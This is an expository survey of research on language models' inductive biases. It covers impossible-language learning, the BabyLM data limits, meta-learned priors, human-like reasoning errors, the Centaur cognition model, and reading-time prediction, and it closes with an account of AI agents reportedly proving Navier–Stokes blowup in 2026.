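For each language, Kallini and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with different random starting values. They made all the languages from the same English text of about 100 million words. The models had no earlier training, so any preference for English had to come from their design and training method.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

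surprisal = −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

A lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The learning curves separated after about 500 of the 3,000 training steps. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by fixed shuffles and then local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. The reversed languages came much closer to their English control, and the difference for word hop was minimal.

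Random shuffling destroys information, so it would raise perplexity even for an ideal learner. But with the fixed shuffles, each shuffled sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence, so an ideal learner that knew the shuffles would predict the shuffled sentences as well as the English ones. GPT-2's higher perplexity on the fixed shuffles therefore reflects what was hard for it to learn.

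Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that this difficulty is unsurprising. A fixed shuffle uses a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages, which would take almost any learner longer. They think the languages that GPT-2 learned nearly as well as English matter more, because a child supposedly could not learn them.

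Word hop is a closer test of Chomsky's claim, so Kallini and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the markers. Models trained on a control language, which puts the marker directly after the verb, predicted them best. Models did better when the rule put the marker four tokens after the verb than when it put it four words after, although counting tokens can put the marker inside a word like "bookshelf". People don't perceive language in tokens, so this preference comes from the input format and has no human counterpart.

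The researchers then looked for the mechanism by copying activations from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject. In all three languages, information about the subject moved from the subject's position to the position just before the marker. The models therefore solved the counting rule in much the same way as the natural rule, but the control models developed this mechanism sooner.

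Hunter objects that the control makes this comparison unfair. It puts the marker next to the verb, while word hop puts it at a distance, so GPT-2 may simply find distant markers harder. A fairer rival would put the marker at a distance set by the structure of the sentence, for instance after the verb's object:

- structure: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee"
- counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S"

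If GPT-2 learned the first language more easily than the second, it would have the same bias that linguists attribute to children. Hunter acknowledges that such a language is hard to build, because linguists disagree about how to analyse some sentences.

### Nine languages instead of one

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the experiment with Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways: full reversal, partial reversal, two kinds of shuffle, a marker placed three tokens after each verb, and a swap of only the first and third tokens of each sentence.

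That gave 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible version of it. GPT-2's average perplexity during training was lower for the real language in 28 of them, almost exactly what chance would produce, and in most cases the two perplexity curves nearly coincided. The real language had the lower average in eight of the nine comparisons with the local shuffle, but in only two of nine with full reversal and two of nine with the swap.

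The total of 28 does not show these differences between alterations. If GPT-2 had no preference, the real language would win at least eight of nine comparisons only about 2% of the time. However, the local shuffle was the most favourable of six alterations, so its result is less remarkable than if it were the only alteration tested.

Ziv and colleagues also found that real languages as a group were no easier to learn than impossible ones. Russian, Italian and all their altered versions had higher perplexities than every version of the other seven languages. This is weaker evidence, because perplexity also depends on a language's vocabulary and word endings. Two real languages can have very different perplexities even if children learn them equally easily.

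The two teams used the same model design but prepared the text and trained the models differently. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and split the text at spaces, while Kallini and colleagues used a standard tokenizer that breaks up longer words. Only Kallini and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on them.

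The amount of training may matter too. Both teams trained for 3,000 steps, but a run took about 24 hours in the first study and about one hour in the second, so the second set of models may have processed much less text. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing for 81 sets of text, so they apparently trained one model on each. Without repeated runs, small real differences are hard to tell from chance.

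The results vary between studies. Reversed English, for example, was slightly harder than English for Kallini and colleagues' models, slightly easier for Ziv and colleagues' model, and much harder in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026). In the 2026 study, GPT-2 small ended with a loss (another measure of average surprisal) of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text, again with a single run of each. GPT-2's design alone can't explain these differences.

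### Soft biases

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the view that language models' biases partly match human language. They point out that every impossible language in the study by Kallini and colleagues, which they both worked on, was harder for GPT-2 than English. Their article replies to other critics, including Bowers and Mitchell, not to Ziv and colleagues.

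According to Futrell and Mahowald, neural networks have soft biases, which make some languages easier to learn without excluding the rest. One is a preference for information locality, which means that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Another is the preference for low sensitivity that makes parity hard for transformers. Neither bias is specific to language, but both happen to suit it. They conclude that people may have inborn biases for learning language, but that these need not be strict rules of grammar.

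Locality accounts for much of the ranking that Kallini and colleagues found. Shuffling words in groups of three keeps related words close, while shuffling larger groups spreads them out. Reversal leaves the distance between any two words unchanged, so a learner sensitive only to distance would find reversed English as easy as English. The even-odd shuffle fits this explanation less well. It moves neighbouring words to opposite halves of the sentence, yet GPT-2 learned it about as well as the shuffle in groups of three. Kallini and Potts suggest that this is because many language models have an almost perfect memory for long stretches of text. They propose limiting that memory to see whether models then come closer to human preferences.

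### What would count as human-like

Part of the teams' disagreement is over whether perplexity during training shows how easy a language is to learn, and over which languages to compare. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also argues that linguists have no settled theory of which languages are impossible, so any ranking from less to more impossible is arbitrary.

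The rest of the disagreement is about how to judge a model, so better measurements would not settle it. For Bowers and Mitchell, a model that easily learns even a few impossible languages has failed as a model of human learning. Ziv and colleagues look for a consistent separation between real and impossible languages. Kallini and Potts think human learning is a matter of degree, and want to use a model's pattern of successes and failures to find out which biases help.

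Futrell and Mahowald question whether people meet the strict standard. They cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. But people may learn such rules as puzzles, using different abilities from those children use for language. Chemla and Nefdt describe brain scans that support this. A region associated with grammar was more active when people applied rules based on structure than when they applied rules based on word position.

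Chemla and Nefdt also argue that a model's success with real languages is weak evidence about whether children need inborn biases. Every learner has biases, and developers have spent years keeping the designs that handled language well and dropping the others. GPT-2's preference for English is therefore not that of a neutral learner. Chemla also co-wrote *Biasless Language Models*, where "biasless" can only mean without built-in biases specific to language.

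Chemla and Nefdt's most striking example of a non-human generalization involves models trained on ordinary text. A person who wanted a model to name a country's capital would write something like "The capital city of France is". Researchers have used automatic search to find nonsense strings that produce the right capital more often than the English prompt does. Chemla and Nefdt describe these strings as a secret language that the model learned along with English. The comparison with people is incomplete because nobody can search a person's responses in the same way, but no child is known to pick up a second code while learning English.

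On present evidence, GPT-2 has at most a weak preference for human-like languages, and the strength of that preference varies with the training set-up. It is strongest when the alternative is an arbitrarily shuffled language, and weakest when the alternative uses reversal or counting rules, which linguists also consider impossible. Inductive bias explains the gaps between languages that remain within a single study, because the models read the same sentences in different orders. Differences between studies come more from the text, tokenization and training settings.

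### The data gap

Kallini and colleagues used text from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly the amounts of language that an English-speaking child might experience. The full collection has about 100 million words. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, more than 10,000 times as many.

BabyLM began in 2023 and limits entrants to either 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test of grammar consists of minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical:

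- "Who will the judge and the spy visit?"
- "Who will the judge visit the spy and?"

A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. This test is easier than what people do, because people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, and a model could pass half the time by guessing.

Models in the competitions have learned a useful amount of grammar from child-sized amounts of data, but Bazin and colleagues found that such models generally remain below human level. GPT-BERT, the most successful innovation, won the second competition. It learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words. The following year's winners in both size classes used its design, and their training hid easily predicted words less often to focus on harder ones.

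Making the data more childlike has helped much less. Entrants tried presenting simple sentences before complicated ones, as parents tend to do, but this did not consistently improve results. Training on speech addressed to children has also had mixed effects. Such speech made up only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text, and the following year's winner in the 10-million-word class used none. Only 39% of the data in the first official collections was "developmentally plausible", according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025).

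The word limits also understate how much the models read, because a model can go through the same text repeatedly. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training. The organizers justified this by saying that people can also return to remembered sentences, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers gave no evidence for this. However, comparing word counts is unfair to text models, because they get only the words, while a child can also see what people are talking about and get a response.

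If child-sized data leaves models behind children, stronger inductive biases might make up some of the difference.

### Training a network to have a chosen bias

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, gave a network a bias of their choosing before it saw any English. They used meta-learning, with artificial languages as the practice problems. The procedure had three steps:

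1. They wrote a Bayesian model that generates artificial languages from a few building blocks, such as "one or more copies of". A typical language consists of an A, one or more Cs, and then an F or a B, so it contains ACF and ACCB. The model makes languages with short descriptions more probable.
2. They drew a language from this model, trained a temporary copy of the network on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others.
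3. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights, so that the next copy would learn better, and then repeated the process with a new language.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training went through 25,000 rounds.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 artificial languages that were not in its training data. It learned them from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner designed for the task, while an identical network without the special training needed about ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

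The benefit was smaller for English. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the specially trained network reached a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference was larger with less text. When small networks learned from one thirty-second of the data, about 270,000 words, the perplexities were 51.2 and 57.4. We would expect this of an inductive bias, which matters most when the data leave many possibilities open.

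The artificial languages also affected which parts of English the network learned well. Many of them allowed a pattern to repeat any number of times, and the network was usually better than the ordinary network at sentences with several phrases in a row, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". It was sometimes better and sometimes worse on other points of grammar.

Well and colleagues found that the network had learned the artificial languages less well than the original test suggested. That test used only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network had seen in training. The researchers tested it on longer strings from a language in which a number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As, but no more. A Bayesian learner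 had found the general rule, which works for any number. A person who noticed the rule could also apply it to longer strings by counting.

They also trained the network for longer on each language, and its predictions for new strings got worse as it fitted the training examples more closely. They argue that the network never had a Bayesian prior, because a prior would have kept constraining its predictions. The special training only gave it a good starting point. Those starting weights still count as an inductive bias, since they changed how the network generalized from a few examples, but the bias wore off with further training.

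The network may also have acquired reusable parts rather than a general preference for simple languages. Goodale et al. (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that meta-learning on a single artificial language could help a network as much as meta-learning on 5,000, if that language encouraged it to develop something useful, such as a way to count.

Which parts a network can acquire depends on its design. McCoy and Griffiths used an LSTM, a recurrent network. When they tried the same training on transformers, it worked less well, probably because transformers are worse at some of the patterns used to build the artificial languages.

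## Everyday reasoning, where people and models make the same mistakes

GPT-2's preferences among languages resembled people's weakly at best, but language models resemble people much more closely when answering simple questions about everyday events. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 language models several hundred such questions, and the people and models tended to get the same ones wrong.

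### Soup, stoves and Chicago

Each question was a short story with a blank and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". People and models did very well on this. In another version, the soup is on the table. Turning on the stove should not heat it, so the right answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer". People also did well when the story said the soup got colder and they had to work out where it was.

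Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 questions in 11 categories. People averaged 71%, where guessing would score 50%. On questions about whether an action changed an object's state, people scored 92% when it did and 79% when it didn't. For example, if Ali fills the sink, an empty glass on the table stays dry. Like the models, people tended to expect an action to have an effect.

Other questions were about direction. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still to the north, and the same is true of a painting. People were right 64% of the time about cities and other distant landmarks, but only 58% of the time about nearby objects such as paintings. The models showed the same gap. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that "Chicago" brings to mind a map on which north is fixed, while "painting" suggests a room, where people seldom think about north. If so, nearby objects should have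 been easier in questions about "in front of" and "behind". According to the paper's discussion, they were, but its results show the opposite: people scored 67% on nearby objects and 75% on distant ones. Distant landmarks may therefore be easier for some other reason.

Gemma-4-12B matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model favoured the right answer. The match was weaker on individual questions, but in 15 of the 22 combinations the model's answers correlated with individual people's about as well as people's answers did with one another's. The models still predicted human accuracy after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were in ordinary text.

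These correlations are better evidence than shared wrong answers, because a question with two options has only one wrong answer. Gemma-4-12B was right 61% of the time, so it and a typical person would agree on 55% of the questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. But unrelated mistakes would not make the same questions hard for both.

Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later retested each person on the questions they had got wrong. Someone who had got a question wrong was about 3.8 times as likely to get it wrong the second time, and some people defended their wrong answers in writing.

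### Whether "warmer" is a mistake

The questions in another set differed only in the object. When the coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this when the object was stew.

The answer key counts the stew and coffee stories as the same problem, but a reader might reasonably see a difference. People don't usually mention a stove unless it matters to the story, so if Ali turns one on while there is stew on the table, Ali is probably about to heat the stew. Few people heat a cup of coffee that way. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the stories are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely answer. "Warmer" may therefore be a sensible guess about an incomplete story, but ambiguity doesn't explain the answer that Chicago moves to the south when Ali turns around.

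This also suggests that the shared bias could come from stories, where the events a writer mentions usually affect what happens next. People learn to expect this, and a model that learns to predict what people write could too. The expectation is an acquired inductive bias that works well on ordinary text and fails on questions designed to violate it. If this is right, people and models resemble each other here because they have learned from similar material, and the resemblance is weak evidence about their built-in biases.

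### More accurate models, less human mistakes

DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average. They matched people less closely than Gemma-4-12B did because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. The most accurate models did not match people best, which suggests that better training does not steadily move a model's biases closer to people's.

The researchers' way of measuring the match probably exaggerates this difference. They could see how strongly the models they ran themselves favoured the right answer, but for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 they recorded only whether the answer was right, which gives much less detail to correlate with human accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time also makes few mistakes to compare with people's. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning still helped to predict which questions people would find hard, so a model may have more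 trouble with those questions too but still answer them correctly.

### Content and structure inside the models

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produced the human-like answers. They studied attention heads, although the paper often calls them neurons, and proceeded in three steps:

1. For each question they wrote three versions with a different structure and three with different content. Changing "north" to "south" alters the structure and therefore the right answer. Changing "painting" to "mountain" alters only the content, and the right answer stays the same.
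2. They copied one head's activations from an altered version into the model while it worked on the original question. They measured how much this changed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers.
3. They ranked the heads by whether changes of content or changes of structure had more effect.

The models had some heads that were sensitive to content and others that were sensitive to structure. When the researchers switched off the heads most sensitive to content, Gemma-4-12B's match with people fell quickly. Switching off the heads most sensitive to structure harmed the match less than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they analysed most closely. The activations of the content heads also better predicted human accuracy on questions left out of the analysis.

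Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching makes the models resemble people. They say a model responds to the whole familiar situation, including the stew, and doesn't reduce it to an abstract rule about heat. They argue that people reason about everyday events in a similar way, and that this usually helps because the details often matter.

The experiment supports the claim about models better than the claim about people, and even for models it has two weaknesses. First, content heads tend to be in earlier layers, which all the later layers depend on, and switching them off reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off other heads. Some of the lost resemblance to people may therefore come from general damage, and random heads from the same layers would have made a fairer comparison. Second, the researchers chose content heads because they make a model's confidence vary when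 the objects change, and they measured the match with people by how accuracy varies from question to question, so some of the result follows from how they chose the heads. For people, the evidence consists only of their answers, because the same experiment can't be done on them.

### Logic problems with believable answers

People reason better when the content of a problem supports the logical answer. Psychologists call this a content effect, and they had found it in people long before language models existed. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested for it in people and in several models of the time, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers.

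Suppose all students read, and some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway. If "write essays" becomes "are professors", the logic is the same, but people are much less likely to accept the argument because the conclusion sounds false. In an earlier experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In the new tests, people and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

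The Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s, shows a larger effect. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. Turning over the 3 is useless because the rule allows any letter behind it.

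Far more people solve the puzzle when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The correct choice is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In one study, even mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time. In the tests by Lampinen and colleagues, people did no better than chance overall, though those who took longer did better, mostly on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, and the content of the rule affected them more than it affected people.

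Problems that were hard for people tended to be hard for models, even among problems of the same type. The probabilities that models gave to the possible answers were also related to how long people took to respond.

Psychologists have often explained content effects by a mechanism that applies to only one kind of task. The models had no such mechanism built in but still showed similar effects, so learning from ordinary text is enough to produce them. That makes a general explanation of the human effects more plausible, though they could still have a different cause in people.

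### Performance and competence

Most adults can explain that a number is even if its last digit is even. But in experiments by Lupyan, people often judged 798 to be odd. Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. People who misjudge 798 have the competence, but their performance falls short of it.

Researchers have not always applied the distinction equally to people and models. When a person makes a mistake about soup, we assume that they still know how stoves work, but when a language model makes the same mistake, critics often conclude that it can't reason. Studdiford and Lupyan object that, by this standard, people can't reason either.

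However, a claim of hidden competence needs evidence, or it could excuse any failure. One kind of evidence is success at using the same knowledge in another form. People who think that soup on the table gets warmer can still work out that if the soup got colder, it was on the table, so they know what a stove heats. Another kind is improvement under better conditions. For example, people who spent longer on the Wason task scored higher. GPT-4o showed hidden competence of this kind in the number game.

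A person can know a rule and consistently fail to apply it, so repeated mistakes rule out a momentary lapse without showing that the person lacks competence. Studdiford and Lupyan note that someone who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the error.

The conditions in their study also differed between people and models. People could read each story for as long as they liked, while models were prompted to reply with only the missing word or phrase. Giving people only a second or two to answer would show whether hurrying makes them more like Gemma-4-12B. Letting that model write out its reasoning would show whether it becomes more like DeepSeek-R1.

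### Ten million human choices

If a model gave the same answers as people in enough situations, we might conclude that it thinks as they do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt so far to build such a model. The researchers described 160 psychology experiments in words, along with about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in them. They then fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far. The resulting model, Centaur, has only 0.15% more weights than Llama.

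The researchers scored the models by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person made. A score of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^−L, so Centaur's 0.44 on people left out of its training data corresponds to 64%. The table converts the other scores the same way. A "specialist model" is one that psychologists designed for one kind of task.

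| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

The test with a new story replaced the spaceships in the training version with flying carpets. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did in every case, so what it had learned carried over to new tasks. The comparison with the specialist models is less fair, because psychologists normally adjust such a model to each individual, whereas here each model used one set of values for everyone.

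Centaur also predicted how long people took to respond, on the assumption that people are slower when a choice is less certain. Its uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialist models'. These percentages include variation explained by general differences, such as some people being slower than others, so the gap between the models matters more than the 87%. After the fine-tuning, the model's activations were also better at predicting brain activity in 94 people who were making decisions in a scanner.

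Fine-tuning on human choices made Centaur behave more like people, so its success shows little about the biases language models have by themselves. Llama had none of this training, so its scores are more relevant. It predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialist models did.

### Predicting a person and acting like one

If someone presses the left button 50 times and then the right button 50 times because the better prize has moved, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a player who started on the left and followed that rule would never switch. So a model can predict a person's next choice very well without having the ability the task is meant to test.

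Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to test Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one task, the first option paid out 80% of the time for 50 turns, and then only 20% of the time. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option until the end. Llama's own play looked more like the simulated learner's. A comparison with real people would have made the test stronger, though people are known to switch within several turns of such a change.

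In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to discover a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur, which was not trained on this test, kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

Results conflict on another task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play it alone and reported that it earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues later looked at how its choices changed from turn to turn and with the number of turns left, and did not find the human pattern. Evidently, a model can match people's totals while making its choices differently.

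### A predictor that ignores its instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked how much Centaur relied on understanding the task. They took the four tasks on which it had matched people best and deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer "J", or deleted everything except the list of buttons the person had pressed.

Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the list of buttons. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or alternate.

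The order to answer "J" is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur had to predict what a person would do next, and the text still contained a record of that person pressing other buttons. Someone who read the order and the record would also expect the person to keep ignoring the order. The list of buttons is stronger evidence, because it shows that a predictor can beat the specialist models on some tasks without being told what the task is. A high score on those tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model thinks about them as people do. Centaur did predict better with the full text, so it was using some of the information missing from the list.

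In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that Liu and Ding have not refuted the wider research programme, because they retested only four tasks. But he thinks they have shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's developers.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A critique also titled *Centaur* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought, and so behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes a simple change or gives an absurd instruction. In Griffiths's terms, Centaur learned the choices of people with limited time and memory without having those limits itself.

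Bowers and colleagues want models of the mind to face severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) applies this idea from the philosophy of science to their work. Predicting the next button press is not a severe test of the claim that a model thinks like a person, because guessing "same as last time" can do well. Testing whether the model notices by itself that the better prize has moved is more severe. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly criticizes inferring that a model shares human mechanisms because it reproduces human behaviour.

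### Where readers look back

Eye movements during reading give researchers a more detailed record of human processing than a list of choices does, because they show where people slow down and go back. "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" is a garden-path sentence, which leads readers towards the wrong structure. Most readers first think that the hiker found a dog, and have to change their minds when they reach "was".

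One theory is that all of this difficulty comes from surprisal, the measure of unpredictability used in the language experiments, and that "was" is hard to read only because it is unexpected. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, using 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal values from language models. Many of the 409 sets came from related models, including 152 copies of eight models saved at different stages of training.

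The researchers first measured how much each extra bit of surprisal slowed people down in ordinary sentences. They used that rate to predict how much harder garden-path sentences would be than clear versions, such as "The hiker found that the dog was a delightful companion". The table gives averages for three types of garden-path sentence.

| Extra difficulty | People | Closest model prediction |
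|---|---|---|
| Time on the confusing word before reading on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Looks back from the confusing word | 92% more | 8% more |
| Looks back from the next word | 102% more | 21% more |
| Time on the confusing word, including rereading | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Time on the next word, including rereading | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal explained how long people paused when they carried on reading, but very little of the rereading. A larger penalty for surprising words would not fix this. Even at a generous 12.4 ms per bit, an extra 419 ms, a low estimate for the last row, would require 34 extra bits, meaning the confusing word would have to be about 17 billion times less likely than the same word in the clear sentence. In the model with this rate, the highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences was 25 bits.

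Words in ordinary text also caused much less rereading than words with the same surprisal in garden-path sentences. For words with a surprisal between 12 and 15 bits, reading time including rereading averaged 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences, so it cannot depend on surprisal alone.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that people have a separate process for noticing and repairing a wrong reading of a sentence. Models that had explicit grammar or forgot some of the earlier words did not predict the rereading either. The result doesn't show that language models misunderstand garden-path sentences, since surprisal is only one of the measurements researchers can take from a model. But a transformer can use all the earlier words at every step, and it has no obvious equivalent of a reader's eyes moving back.

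Among larger models, those that predict text better are also worse at predicting how people read. In 2020, *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* generally found the opposite with smaller models. In the garden-path study, more parameters and more training text led to smaller predicted effects. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best*, propose that reading time depends on simple statistics about short runs of words, while the best models have learned more complicated patterns. As with DeepSeek-R1 on the everyday questions, a model that exceeds human ability at a task can become less useful for predicting what people do.

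### Who did what to whom

"The dog found the hiker" and "The hiker found the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. *When word order matters*, a study in *eLife*, tested whether models and brains treat such differences alike. The researchers scanned 30 people while each read 108 sentences designed to separate sentence structure from word meaning.

The researchers could not compare a model's activations with brain activity directly, so they compared patterns of similarity. If two sentences produce similar activity in the brain, a human-like model should also represent them similarly. Transformers did better on this measure than models that ignored word order. But all the transformers did poorly, and they did significantly worse than models built to represent relations between words, such as who found whom. Transformers and brains differed most clearly on sentences with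 similar words but different structures.

This difference would be harder to see in ordinary text, where two sentences about different events usually contain different words. A model could then match the brain fairly well by tracking word meanings alone. That may be one reason researchers often find a closer match when people read varied, natural sentences. The controlled sentences are a stricter test, though they are less typical of what people read.

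The study shows that structure has more influence on the brain's overall response to a sentence than on the transformers'. A language model that matches the brain poorly here could still identify who found whom, because it may hold that information in a small part of its activations, where it has little effect on an overall measure of similarity.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A model can give the same answer as a person but reach it by different steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition showed. Each method in these studies can rule out some differences in process but misses others.

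| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Which problems are hard for both, and which details change the answer | Whether the same steps produced them |
| Response times and eye movements | Where people need extra effort, even when they answer correctly | What to compare them with in a model |
| Brain recordings | Whether people and models group the same things together | Whether either one uses that grouping to answer |
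| Interventions on a model | Which parts of the model cause its answers | Whether people have anything similar |

A transformer spends the same amount of computation on every token, so researchers need another measure to compare with people's response times. Centaur's uncertainty predicted those times well, but in the study of probabilistic judgements, the length of GPT-5's written reasoning barely did. Researchers who used only one of these measures would reach opposite conclusions about how alike people and models are, depending on which they chose.

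Interventions are the only method in the table that shows causes, but they work only on models. The nearest equivalent for people is to change the conditions, for instance by limiting their time or giving them something else to remember, and see which answers get worse. The evidence is strongest when such a change separates two processes in people and an intervention separates the same two in a model. Russin and colleagues came close to this when they compared ranking from memory with ranking by reasoning.

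## Solving famous mathematical problems

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. If language models have different inductive biases from people, they may have found these proofs by trying approaches that people would not. But their success could also come from drawing on far more of the literature than any one person knows, from companies running thousands of copies of them at once, or from training that rewards answers a computer can check.

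### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blowup.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that a fluid at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (OpenAI, 2026), is about 165 pages long. It starts from the observation that you can choose a flow first and then work out what outside force would produce it. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth.

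The proof uses a vortex that spirals inward and gets thinner as it speeds up. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of its core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The core's energy depends on its volume and the square of its speed:

radius² × height × speed² = τ × τ^(1/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

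If h is 0.005, then when the remaining time falls to a ten-thousandth of its initial value, the speed has risen by a factor of about 105 and the core's energy has fallen to about 1/87 of its initial value. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite.

The vortex does not join neatly onto the calmer fluid around it. Sustaining the flow in the ring between them would take a force that also becomes infinite. The proof therefore adds small ripples there, which the surrounding flow amplifies, and the momentum they carry replaces the missing force. The vortex also has to be slightly lopsided, because the ripples near the middle of a symmetrical one would not grow enough. Further corrections remove the remaining errors.

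The paper cites precedents for most of these steps. Mathematicians had already used fast oscillations to produce a chosen stress in a fluid, and others had studied how rotating flows amplify waves. A specialist could have tried any of these steps, but combining them took an enormous amount of calculation.

### How the agents worked

On 1 September, OpenAI began using a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. OpenAI told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a blowup, for which the official rules allow a smooth outside force.

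The agents also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

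The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Assuming the finished paper has roughly 1,000 tokens a page, they wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for every token in it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the computing cost an estimated several million dollars.

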